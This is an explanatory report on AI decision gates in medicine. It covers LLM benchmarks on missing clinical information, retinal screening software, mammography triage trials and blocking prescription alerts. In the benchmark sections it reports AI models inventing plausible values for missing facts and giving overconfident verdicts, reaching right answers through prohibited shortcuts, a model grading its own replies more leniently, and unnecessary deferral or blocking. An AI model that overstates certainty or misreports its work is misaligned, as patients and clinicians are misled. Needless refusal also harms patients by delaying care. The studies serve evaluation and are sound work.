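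An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points, so the patient is at high risk regardless of the missing answers. A patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and stroke history are missing, could have anywhere from 1 to 4 points, so it is unclear whether that patient is at high risk.

Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, built 94 cases from 16 scores of this kind. If Sₘᵢₙ and Sₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest totals that the missing items allow, and T is the threshold, the available facts settle the case when

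Sₘᵢₙ ≥ T or Sₘₐₓ < T.

Otherwise it is open. This is the value of information in its simplest form.

Eight models answered "met", "not met" or "unable to determine", and the team tested each model only on scores it could explain correctly. With complete information, the models were right in 93% to 100% of cases. On open cases, they were right only 11% to 64% of the time with a plain prompt. The team also tried a cautious prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning and encouraged the model to choose "unable to determine" when unsure. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the models, first with the plain prompt and then with the cautious one.

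| Model | Incomplete but settled | Incomplete and open |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 85% | 11% → 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% → 100% | 43% → 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% → 93% | 57% → 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% → 62% | 64% → 86% |

A physician examined 125 wrong answers that the models had reached through step-by-step reasoning. In 102 of them, the model had assumed a plausible value for a missing item and then reached a firm conclusion. A gate that did this with a lisinopril renewal would treat a missing potassium result as normal.

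Watanabe and colleagues argue that reducing premature answers inevitably increases unnecessary abstention, because models that did better on open cases tended to do worse on settled ones. The results for individual models are more encouraging. Under the cautious prompt, Llama 4 Maverick lost 19 points on settled cases, but the other three models in the table lost none.

The same group's follow-up suggests that newer models can do the logic if they have enough time to reason. In *When to Stop Asking*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of incomplete cases, one settled and one open, and asked which was settled, so guessing would be wrong half the time. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 34.2% of the basic pairs without reasoning and in 1.7% at its maximum reasoning setting.

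However, the models tended to treat a case with more information as one with enough information. When the team added a relevant fact that did not settle the open case, Claude Opus 4.5's error rate rose from 12.5% to 23.3%, even at its highest reasoning setting. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 was wrong in 52.5% of these pairs, about the rate expected from guessing. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead made models that were not reasoning less likely to call the longer case settled.

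A gate should therefore not measure sufficiency by the number of completed fields. Where a written scoring rule exists, ordinary software can judge sufficiency without a language model, by calculating Sₘᵢₙ and Sₘₐₓ exactly from correctly extracted facts.

### Searching a whole hospital record

Much of the difficulty with a real record is extracting the facts, which are spread over years of notes, laboratory results and prescriptions. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems can search such a record and tell when it doesn't answer the question. Clinicians developed 25 scenarios, and the team applied each to 30 patients from a database of one academic hospital's records, for a total of 750 cases. The systems can also consult a library of clinical policies. They return one of four verdicts: yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, or indeterminate because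 the case is medically ambiguous.

One scenario asks whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The answer is yes if any creatinine reading in that period is at least 0.3 milligrams per decilitre above the patient's baseline or at least 1.5 times the baseline. A no requires at least two readings below both thresholds, because a single reading could miss the peak. A patient with only one normal reading therefore gets the verdict "lack of data". If the patient is on long-term dialysis, the creatinine thresholds don't apply and the verdict is "medically ambiguous".

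These two indeterminate verdicts are a big improvement on a single "don't know", but a gate would need finer distinctions. If the record shows no CT scan at all, the case is outside the scope of the question, but the benchmark's rules class it as lack of data, the same as a case where the patient needs one more blood test.

Sixteen AI systems took the test, and their accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. All of them gave firm answers too readily. They answered yes or no in 21.3% to 55.3% of the cases where the correct verdict was indeterminate, but deferred in only 7.3% to 16.5% of the cases where the record settled the question. The table shows six of the systems, including the best and worst on each kind of error.

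| System | Accuracy | Answered when it should have deferred | Deferred when it should have answered | Defect-free accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 38.7% | 7.7% | 71.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 32.0% | 10.5% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 72.9% | 38.0% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 21.3% | 11.2% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8% | 39.3% | 16.5% | 60.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 55.3% | 10.5% | 54.7% |

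The two error rates have different denominators. The published percentages fit 150 cases that called for deferral and 600 that did not. By those counts, Claude Opus 5 answered 48 cases that it should have deferred and deferred 63 that it should have answered. If a hospital used these verdicts as a gate, 165 cases would go to a person, more than a third of them unnecessarily. The other 585 would pass, including the 48 whose records did not support a firm answer. The team deliberately included many difficult records, so an ordinary caseload would give different proportions.

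### Right verdicts reached by shortcuts

The last column of the table counts a verdict only if it was correct and the system took no prohibited shortcut. Clinicians listed these shortcuts for each scenario. Examples are inferring a diagnosis from an administrative code alone, and treating the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place. An AI judge then compared each system's report with the log of its searches.

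This defect-free accuracy was 4.8 to 14.8 points below ordinary accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest drop, although it was the best of the 16 models at not answering when it should defer. About one in five of its correct verdicts relied on a shortcut. A shortcut that gives the right answer on a test can fail later, for instance when the administrative code is wrong.

In one case, a patient with cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) was in hospital with fluid in the abdomen and confusion caused by the liver disease. Infection of the fluid can trigger such confusion, but nobody had taken a sample, so the record could neither confirm nor exclude infection. The correct verdict was lack of data. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a firm answer, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%, and seven of the 13 answered that there was no infection.

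GPT-5.6 Sol's report warned that an important possible cause had not been investigated, but its verdict was still "no". The three systems that gave the correct verdict met none of the clinicians' criteria for a sound investigation. A gate that checks only the final verdict would miss GPT-5.6 Sol's warning, so it should also check the report for unresolved questions.

Repeated attempts and longer reasoning helped little. Chatrath's team ran five systems three times each on a subset of 148 cases, and each system gave the same wrong verdict all three times in 13.5% to 20.9% of cases. Qiu and colleagues' gate falls back on agreement between attempts, which would not catch those errors. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.6% at low reasoning effort and 72.3% at high effort, where it produced 72% more output. Extra reasoning had helped greatly in *When to Stop Asking*, where the prompt contained the rule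 and all the known facts. In a hospital record, the harder part seems to be finding the right evidence and deciding what it can support.

The reference verdicts also have weaknesses. Three AI models produced them using the full decision rules for each scenario. The models agreed on 556 cases and split two to one on 183, for which the majority verdict was used. Clinicians decided the remaining 11. When clinicians checked a sample, they agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts but only 18 of 24 majority verdicts. At that rate, clinicians would dispute about 46 of the 183 majority verdicts, or 6% of the whole benchmark. The five most accurate systems are within three points of one another, so their order means little. GPT-5.5, the most accurate, was also one of the three models that produced the reference verdicts.

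The tested systems received the question but not the full decision rules. Some of their premature answers may therefore reflect a different standard for sufficient evidence, such as whether one normal creatinine reading is enough. But a few disputed labels would not easily explain why premature answers were the more frequent error, as a share of the cases where each error was possible, in all 16 systems and again in the 148-case subset, which had a different mix of verdicts.

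### Asking before advising

An AI system that talks to patients can ask for missing information. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether models notice when they need to. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and checked whether the reply acknowledged the gap, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question. As judged by models from other companies, Claude Opus 4.8 gave an overconfident answer in 8% of conversations, Grok 4.3 in 21%, GPT-5.5 in 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33%.

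The results depended heavily on the choice of judge. GPT-5.5's overconfidence rate was only 14% when it marked its own replies. In a blinded sample of 50 replies, the four AI judges accepted between 66% and 84%, while the stricter of two independent clinicians accepted 52%. The true rates of overconfidence may therefore be higher. However, the deletion was crude. Afrasyab reviewed 33 of the shortened prompts and found 14 still answerable.

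In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested whether asking for more information leads to better decisions. They presented each of 50 synthetic patients with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the recorded evidence revealed, which gave 200 situations. A model could diagnose, ask for one more item or defer to a clinician. It was not told how much evidence remained hidden. If it asked, it chose a question from a list, saw the answer, and then had to diagnose or defer.

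Three models given the same evidence disagreed on which action to take in 137 of the 200 situations. When all the evidence had been revealed, Qwen 3.8 27B still requested more in half the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

Qwen's questions were also not clearly better than random ones. It diagnosed correctly in 43.8% of situations after its own question and in 38.1% after a randomly chosen one, a difference that could be due to chance. Its own questions mainly seemed to make it more likely to give a diagnosis. About two thirds of the diagnoses it gave were correct after either kind of question.

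Yang and Wu then compared this arrangement with a simpler one in which Qwen could only diagnose or abstain. The counts below are derived from their published figures.

| Qwen's result in 200 situations | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

When the model had the option to ask a question, it gave 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones. The error rate among the diagnoses it gave rose from 23% to 28%. The test covered one fairly small model with one question per case, and a clinician might also want more information than the synthetic record contained. Still, an AI system that asks questions is not necessarily safer, so a hospital has to test whether the answers improve the decisions.

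For a narrow task such as renewing a prescription, the hospital can avoid the problem by setting the questions in advance, as the Utah proposals for blood thinners would.

### Photographs of the retina

AI systems that can report unreadable input have been used longest in screening for diabetic eye disease. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and screening programmes photograph it to find the damage early. A cataract or a small pupil can spoil the photograph, so the software can report that an image is ungradable instead of recommending for or against referral.

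In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised its first autonomous diagnostic AI, IDx-DR. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the device achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity in a 900-patient trial. In the trial report, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) based those figures on only the 819 patients who had both a result from the device and a usable reference grading. They reported separately that the device gave a result for 96.1% of patients with a usable reference grading. A clinic needs this third figure too, because a device could raise its sensitivity and specificity by giving no result for difficult eyes.

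Conditions in ordinary clinics were harder. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system in 11 clinics in Thailand. The system rejected 21% of 1,838 images in its first six months. Many screening rooms were too bright for good photographs, and patients whose images were rejected might have to travel to a specialist elsewhere.

More recent rates of ungradable images vary widely. In the deployments covered by the scoping review *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, 3% to 24% of images were ungradable. The review also cites a study in which the AI rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist only 16%. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* reports 4 ungradable images out of 1,996 in a programme that used the EyeArt software.

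An AI system may reject few images because it fails to recognise the ungradable ones, so a low rejection rate does not show that a clinic's photographs are good. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a system that rejected only 4 of 686 eyes at a community health centre in India. Human graders found 50 of the same eyes ungradable, 21 of them with cataracts. Those 50 included the 4 that the software rejected, so it accepted 46 eyes that the graders could not assess.

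Part of the variation comes from how studies define an ungradable image. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* counted an image as ungradable if its two raters disagreed about whether it could be graded, which gives a higher rate than requiring both to reject it. Some patients also never reach the image-quality check because images are missing. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* found that this prevented IDx-DR from analysing 7.8% of patients, compared with 5.7% for a rival, RetCAD. IDx-DR needs two images of each eye, which is a problem for patients with only one eye, whereas RetCAD can work from a single image.

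Many retinal studies, like many coronary CT studies, leave out unreadable images. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites an earlier review in which nearly 31 studies excluded such images from their results. Studies should report how many patients had an ungradable result, who made that judgement, and what happened to those patients next.

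### Who bears the cost of abstention

Each abstention creates work for staff and delays for patients, which is a serious objection to encouraging AI systems to abstain. In the study where the AI rejected 36% of images, it also classed 41% as needing referral, compared with 24% by manual assessment, a 72% increase. Yang and Wu warn that inappropriate deferral can delay care and add to clinicians' workload. Watanabe and colleagues warn that unnecessary questions in an emergency, or unnecessary invasive tests, can harm patients.

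The number of unnecessary reviews depends on how often information is really missing. With the cautious prompt in ClinDet-Bench, Llama 4 Maverick gained 22 points on open cases and lost 19 on settled ones. If the two kinds were equally common, and all the lost answers became abstentions, the hospital would do about 0.9 unnecessary reviews for each premature answer it avoided. If nine cases in ten were settled, it would do nearly eight. In the renewal example, eight reviews add up to a loss of 16, and a wrong pass has a loss of 100. The cautious prompt would therefore still reduce the total loss if at least about one in six of the premature answers would have led to an unsafe pass. It might not do so for a low-risk drug or in a badly overloaded clinic.

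The objection is strongest when every gap triggers the same burdensome response, such as a specialist appointment for every dark photograph. Simpler responses are often available. *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology* recommends immediate feedback to the camera operator, repeat photographs when quality is low, and drops to widen the pupil where feasible. Retaking a photograph takes about a minute if the software reports that it is too dark while the patient is still in the chair, but if the software reports only "ungradable" the next day, the patient has to come back, and some will not.

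## Trials of passing screening mammograms without a human reader

Breast screening programmes mostly have readable images but too few radiologists to read them, whereas the usual difficulty in retinal screening is unreadable photographs. Since most women who attend breast screening have no cancer, radiologists spend much of their time confirming that normal exams are normal. A gate that passed some of those exams without a human reader could save much of that time, and two large trials have tested similar arrangements on women attending screening.

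### Double reading, recall and interval cancers

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about 2,300 second readings. Some programmes withhold the first radiologist's assessment from the second, while others, including the one in Malmö, Sweden, share it and send difficult exams to a consensus meeting.

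A radiologist who suspects cancer recalls the woman for further tests. Most recalls are false alarms. With ordinary double reading, about one in four recalled women had cancer in the Swedish trial described below, and about one in eight in the Spanish trial.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) defines interval cancers as breast cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish trial, told Live Science (*'A second set of eyes'*) that the interval cancer rate is a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer.

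If no radiologist reads an exam that shows a tumour, the mistake may first be discovered as an interval cancer, one diagnosed between screening rounds. But an interval cancer doesn't prove that passing the exam was wrong, because some tumours grow quickly between rounds and others are hidden by dense breast tissue. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which about 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. The harm from passing exams unread is therefore measured by how many more interval cancers occur than in similar women whose exams were read by radiologists. This measure leaves out missed tumours that cause no symptoms before the next round, when they may be larger.

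### AITIC: two strategies for the same exam

Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues ran the AITIC trial in the public screening programme in Córdoba, Spain, from March 2022 to January 2024. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the team assessed each of 31,301 women's exams in two ways. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read the exam without AI. In the AI strategy, a program called Transpara first scored it from 1 to 10. Exams scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with Transpara's help.

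Each woman was her own control, so differences between groups of women cannot explain the results. AITIC was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new strategy was not worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin, which was a relative difference of 5% for both cancers found and recalls.

| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that needed a radiologist | 31,301 | 11,384 |
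| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.19% | 13.23% |

The workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose by 15.2%. Recalls rose by 14.8%, which exceeds the 5% margin, so the AI strategy failed the test on recall, although *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that it passed. The percentages imply about 220 more recalls, which led to the detection of 30 more cancers and to further tests for about 190 more healthy women.

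In Allegretto, the results differed between the two types of exam. Of the women, 17,333 had ordinary digital mammography and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles and builds a picture in layers. With ordinary mammography, cancer detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, both stayed about the same.

### Separating the pass from the decision support

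AITIC removed the readers from low-risk exams and gave the readers of all other exams an AI assistant. Passing an exam unread can only lower the number of cancers found and cannot cause a recall, so the higher detection and the extra recalls both came from the exams that radiologists still read.

The two strategies together found 252 cancers: 174 by both, 54 by the AI strategy only and 24 by the standard strategy only. Transpara had rated 11 of those 24 as low risk. Two radiologists read the other 13 with AI support and did not recall the women. If the programme had kept human readers for the low-risk exams and used AI support for the rest, it could have found up to 239 cancers instead of 228.

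Standard double reading found 198 cancers, including the 11 in low-risk exams. Without the assistant, a programme that passed those exams and read the others as before would have found 187, a fall of 5.6%, which is outside the trial's 5% margin. The AI strategy met the margin for detection because the extra cancers found with the assistant more than made up for those missed by passing exams.

*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a page by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, presents the balance more favourably. It compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it. The like-for-like figures are 24 and 54, which still favour the AI strategy. Any two double readings of the same exams would also differ on some cancers, so the AI may not be the reason for all 54.

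Finding more cancers overall is a good reason to prefer the AI strategy to the standard one, but a weaker reason to leave low-risk exams unread. Some women gained from the AI strategy, while other women's cancers would have passed without a radiologist reading the exam. A programme with enough radiologists could help both groups.

### Cancers among the exams the AI would have passed

Transpara rated 19,917 exams as low risk, and the standard readers found cancer in 11 of them. The error rate among passed cases was therefore at least 5.5 per 10,000. With so few cancers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8 to 9.9 per 10,000. Passing every exam unread would have missed about 80 cancers per 10,000. In Leibig and colleagues' simulation on recorded German exams, the error rate was roughly 3 per 10,000 passed exams, somewhat lower than in this live programme, which used different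 software.

Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis exams. Allegretto's workload figures also give the share of each exam type that passed without a human reader, because each of those exams saved two readings.

| | Mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Pass share | 62.1% | 65.5% |
| Exams the AI would have passed | about 10,800 | about 9,100 |
| Known cancers among them | 2 | 9 |
| Known cancers per 10,000 passed exams | 1.9 | 9.8 |
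| Readings needed to find one of them | about 10,800 | about 2,000 |

The last row bears on whether a radiologist should read these exams. In ordinary double reading, the second reader finds one more cancer in about 2,300 readings, and programmes accept that yield. Reading the tomosynthesis exams that Transpara rated low risk found cancers at about the same rate. A programme that considers a second reader worthwhile would therefore find it hard to justify passing these exams at this threshold, unless it had no radiologists to spare.

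The case for passing the mammography exams looks much better, though it rests on only two cancers. Tomosynthesis may also show radiologists tumours that an ordinary mammogram would hide. If so, the mammography group could contain just as many cancers that neither Transpara nor the readers saw, and the count would be low partly because mammography is a weaker check.

ScreenPoint Medical adds that for 91% of the missed cancers, which fits 10 of the 11, only one of the two standard readers had noticed the cancer. The company takes this as a sign that the tumours were subtle. On average, either radiologist reading alone would have found about 6 of the 11 cancers and missed 5. By this estimate, using one reader instead of none prevents six missed cancers among 19,917 women, and adding a second reader prevents five more.

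### No woman depended on the AI's pass

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists a single group of women whose exams were all double read both with and without Transpara, so no exam actually went without a human reader. If the standard readers suspected cancer in an exam that Transpara had passed with a score of 3, the woman still had further tests, and the researchers could count any cancer found as one that the AI strategy would have missed.

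This design protected the women from the consequences of a wrong pass, but it also prevented the trial from measuring those consequences. Nobody knows how many of the 11 cancers would have appeared within two years, how many would have gone undetected until the next screening round, and how many would never have caused trouble. The trial also can't compare interval cancers between the strategies, because both were applied to every woman.

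The researchers could still follow the other 19,906 women with low scores and count their interval cancers, which might well number more than 11. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same Transpara version in which 87–90% of cancers found at screening had the top score of 10, but only 45% of interval cancers did. Two radiologists would also have missed any interval cancers in the Córdoba group, so the count would reflect the limits of the images and the readers as well as the AI.

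The registry entry also excludes women with breast implants and women with signs or symptoms of cancer. A working gate would have to identify these women before applying the score, since a lump the patient has felt may not appear in the image.

### MASAI: one reader instead of two

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading without AI, and followed them for interval cancers. The image archive assigned each exam after the X-ray. The women were screened between April 2021 and December 2022, and Gommers and colleagues analysed the results of 105,915. The women did not know which kind of reading they received. The radiologists did, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's exams to read.

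In the AI group, Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score while reading, along with marks on suspicious areas for scores of 8 or more. For the 1% of exams with the highest risk, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Exams that Transpara did not score, 0.8% of those in the safety analysis, had ordinary double reading.

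The table uses the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) and the rates that Gommers and colleagues calculated, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
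| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that of the control group, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was below the margin of 1.20 that the team had set in advance, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior. ecancer reports that the AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, but this overstates the result, because the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, calls the 12% fall non-significant. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these figures only descriptively.

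The rise in sensitivity is less direct evidence about missed cancers than it seems. Sensitivity here counts interval cancers as the ones that screening missed. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If it had had 93 interval cancers, like the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from finding cancers that would not otherwise have appeared within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The position paper favours the first possibility, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should help settle this, since they should find fewer cancers in the AI group if the first round merely found them sooner.

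### Lighter review is not a pass

The pass share in MASAI was zero because a radiologist read every exam, including those with a score of 1. The radiologist could recall any woman. In the safety analysis of about 80,000 women, the number of readings fell by 44.3% because most exams needed one reader instead of two. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI, since at least one radiologist still has to read each exam.

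The safety analysis gives some idea of what that radiologist added. Among 30,464 exams with scores of 1 to 7, the band that AITIC counted as normal, the readers found six cancers, or 2.0 per 10,000. This is very close to the 1.9 per 10,000 in AITIC's mammography exams. MASAI used only mammography, with the same version of Transpara. The agreement makes AITIC's count of two cancers somewhat more convincing, but the comparison is loose because MASAI's women were aged 40 to 80, a different company made the X-ray machines, and a single radiologist who knew the score was low might overlook cancers that two independent readers would catch.

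Lång and colleagues wanted the AI's score to influence the radiologists. They expected readers to raise fewer false alarms when they knew that cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer tumours when they knew it was likely. This may work well, but it means the single reader was not an independent check on the AI. If radiologists came to trust low scores so much that they barely looked at the images, mammograms sent for lighter review would effectively pass unread but still be recorded as reviewed by a human.

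The reader also used information that Transpara did not have. Of the 440 recalls among exams with scores of 1 to 9, 114 were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. If no one read these exams, the clinic would need another way to identify these women. For example, it could ask about symptoms at the appointment and refer anyone who has one to a radiologist, whatever her score.

These figures support a reasonable argument for leaving the low-risk exams unread. At the 50 exams an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist took about 100 hours to find one cancer in this band, compared with about four hours for scores of 8 and 9. Without the six cancers found in this band, the AI group in the safety analysis would still have had 238 detected cancers, against 203 in the control group. If cancers had been missed at the same rate in the full trial and all had appeared within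 two years, the AI group would have had about 90 interval cancers instead of 82, or 1.70 per 1,000, still slightly below the control group's 1.76.

That estimate is encouraging but would not have shown that passing mammograms unread is non-inferior. With 90 interval cancers against 93, the confidence interval for the ratio would run from roughly 0.72 to 1.29, which extends past the limit of 1.20. The estimate also compares an unread pass plus AI support for the remaining mammograms with double reading without AI. AITIC combined the same two changes, which made its detection figures look favourable. MASAI also took place at one reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists.

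A screening program would also need to check the cut-off of 7 on its own exams, as with any gate's threshold. Transpara's makers calibrated the scores so that about 70% of exams would fall between 1 and 7, but the share was 76% in MASAI and 64% in AITIC.

### Testing a true pass

A trial of a true pass would first have the AI score every exam, then randomly assign women with low scores to either no reader or the programme's usual reading. Everyone else would have the same reading in both groups, so any difference would come from the pass alone. From the start, radiologists would read the exams of women with symptoms and any exams without a score.

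The researchers would have to follow both groups for interval cancers and through the next screening round, recording the size and stage of each tumour. They could not use the number of cancers found at the first screening as the main result, because by design none would be found in the unread group. They would also need to set in advance how many extra interval cancers they would accept.

Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose that 10 in 10,000 women with low scores have an interval cancer when radiologists read their exams. If leaving the exams unread added 5.5 per 10,000, AITIC's overall rate, a trial would need about 66,000 low-risk women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If it added only 2 per 10,000, as the mammography figures suggest, each group would need about 430,000. These sizes assume that every missed cancer is diagnosed before the next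 screening round, and the trial must be larger if some are not.

Women might reasonably object to being in the unread group, since evidence suggests that a few in every 10,000 have a cancer that a reader would find. Informed consent would be essential, and the trial could start with mammography and the lowest scores. Harm would be hard to detect in time to stop the trial early. MASAI's safety rule allowed the team to stop if screening found too few cancers, which they could know within weeks of the exams. If no one reads the passed exams, the first warning might be an interval cancer a year later, after the programme had passed thousands more.

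The large trials that followed MASAI keep at least one human reader. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) is the registry entry for EDITH, a British trial planned for 660,000 women. In one group, AI replaces the second human reader. In another, one person reads each low-risk exam and two read each high-risk one. The third group has standard double reading. The researchers will count interval cancers over three years, so the trial can test lighter review in far more women than MASAI did.

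The first part of AIMS Norway, which aims to include about 140,000 women, may be more informative about passing exams without a human reader. According to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway*, one radiologist reads each low-risk exam without seeing the AI's result, so a low score cannot make that reader less careful. The AI also scores the control group's exams, but the researchers see those scores only after data collection ends. They could then count the cancers that two radiologists, uninfluenced by the AI, found in exams it would have passed, and check which of those exams were followed by interval cancers.

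## Trials and reviews of blocking alerts

The mammography trials tested what happens when a gate passes cases. The best evidence on blocking comes from the software hospital doctors use to order drugs, most of which follows fixed rules instead of using AI. When a doctor enters an order, the software compares it with a list of known dangers and shows an alert if it finds a match.

Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, describes three types of alert, from strongest to weakest. A hard stop blocks the clinical action outright. A "nearly hard stop" blocks the order unless the doctor certifies, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needs the drug. A soft stop only shows a warning.

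### A nearly hard stop for warfarin

Patients who take warfarin to prevent blood clots are much more likely to have bleeding complications if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a nearly hard stop against this combination in a randomised trial published in 2010.

From August 2006 to February 2007, the team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. Clinicians in one group got the nearly hard stop if they ordered the drugs together. In the other group, a pharmacist warned them about the combination, as was already normal practice. The team counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the first group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the second.

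The university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days, though according to Penn Medicine none of the patients came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because the alert seemed so certain to work that giving some clinicians only the pharmacist's warning would be unethical.

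The measure of success could not detect this problem, because giving up on an antibiotic that the patient needed counted as a success, just as avoiding a dangerous combination did. The ten-minute limit may also have favoured the alert, since a pharmacist who changed a doctor's mind half an hour later would not have affected the result.

At the pharmacist group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have changed the order. The nearly hard stop changed about 85 more than that, but it delayed treatment for four patients, or one for every 21 extra changes. The alert therefore did more good than harm only if a delay was less than about 21 times as bad as the average harm from giving the two drugs together. The trial measured orders and not bleeding, so its results don't show whether this was true. With only four delays, the delay rate is also imprecise and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6%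 to 5.2% of alerts.

Clinicians could appeal against the block, but the hospitals had deliberately made the appeal slow, which obstructed doctors with a good reason to prescribe both drugs as much as careless ones. Appeals should be fast enough for the patient's condition. The doctor should be able to reach someone within minutes who has the authority to release the order, and the order should stay on a monitored list until that person decides.

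The Philadelphia hospitals kept the pharmacist's call. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as in some patients with HIV. Because the combination is sometimes appropriate, human review suits it better than a rule without exceptions.

A way to appeal is even more important when the blocked order came from an AI system. A doctor whose order fails to go through can notice and object, but software that drafts prescription renewals moves on to the next request. Unless the gate notifies the patient or a clinician, nobody will know there is a block to appeal.

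### How often clinicians override alerts

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, found that prescribing improved in 84.1% of them. Only ten studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found an improvement. Most of the alerts interrupted the doctor, but doctors can dismiss many such alerts, so the added effect of a hard stop can't be determined from these totals.

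Besides the delays in Philadelphia, the review describes a rise in surgical-site infections after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics for heart surgery patients. If the alert caused the rise, doctors were wrong to follow it, and a hard stop would have made things worse by removing their discretion. A study of drug doses for people with poor kidney function found compelling evidence of benefit to patients. The review suggests that clinicians may recognise how much those dose adjustments matter.

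Doctors often override softer alerts, and *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, another systematic review, describes the override rate as increasing. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), clinicians are especially likely to ignore warnings that they think have little clinical consequence. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) point out in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* that a large volume of alerts can lead doctors to override important ones as well as trivial ones.

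In the Philadelphia trial, clinicians reordered the drug after 86.5% of the pharmacist group's alerts and 42.8% of the nearly hard stops. Some of those patients needed both drugs, so a high override rate can be a sign of a poor rule rather than careless clinicians. Hospitals should therefore find out how many overrides were justified, and turn off or soften the alerts that clinicians nearly always override for good reason.

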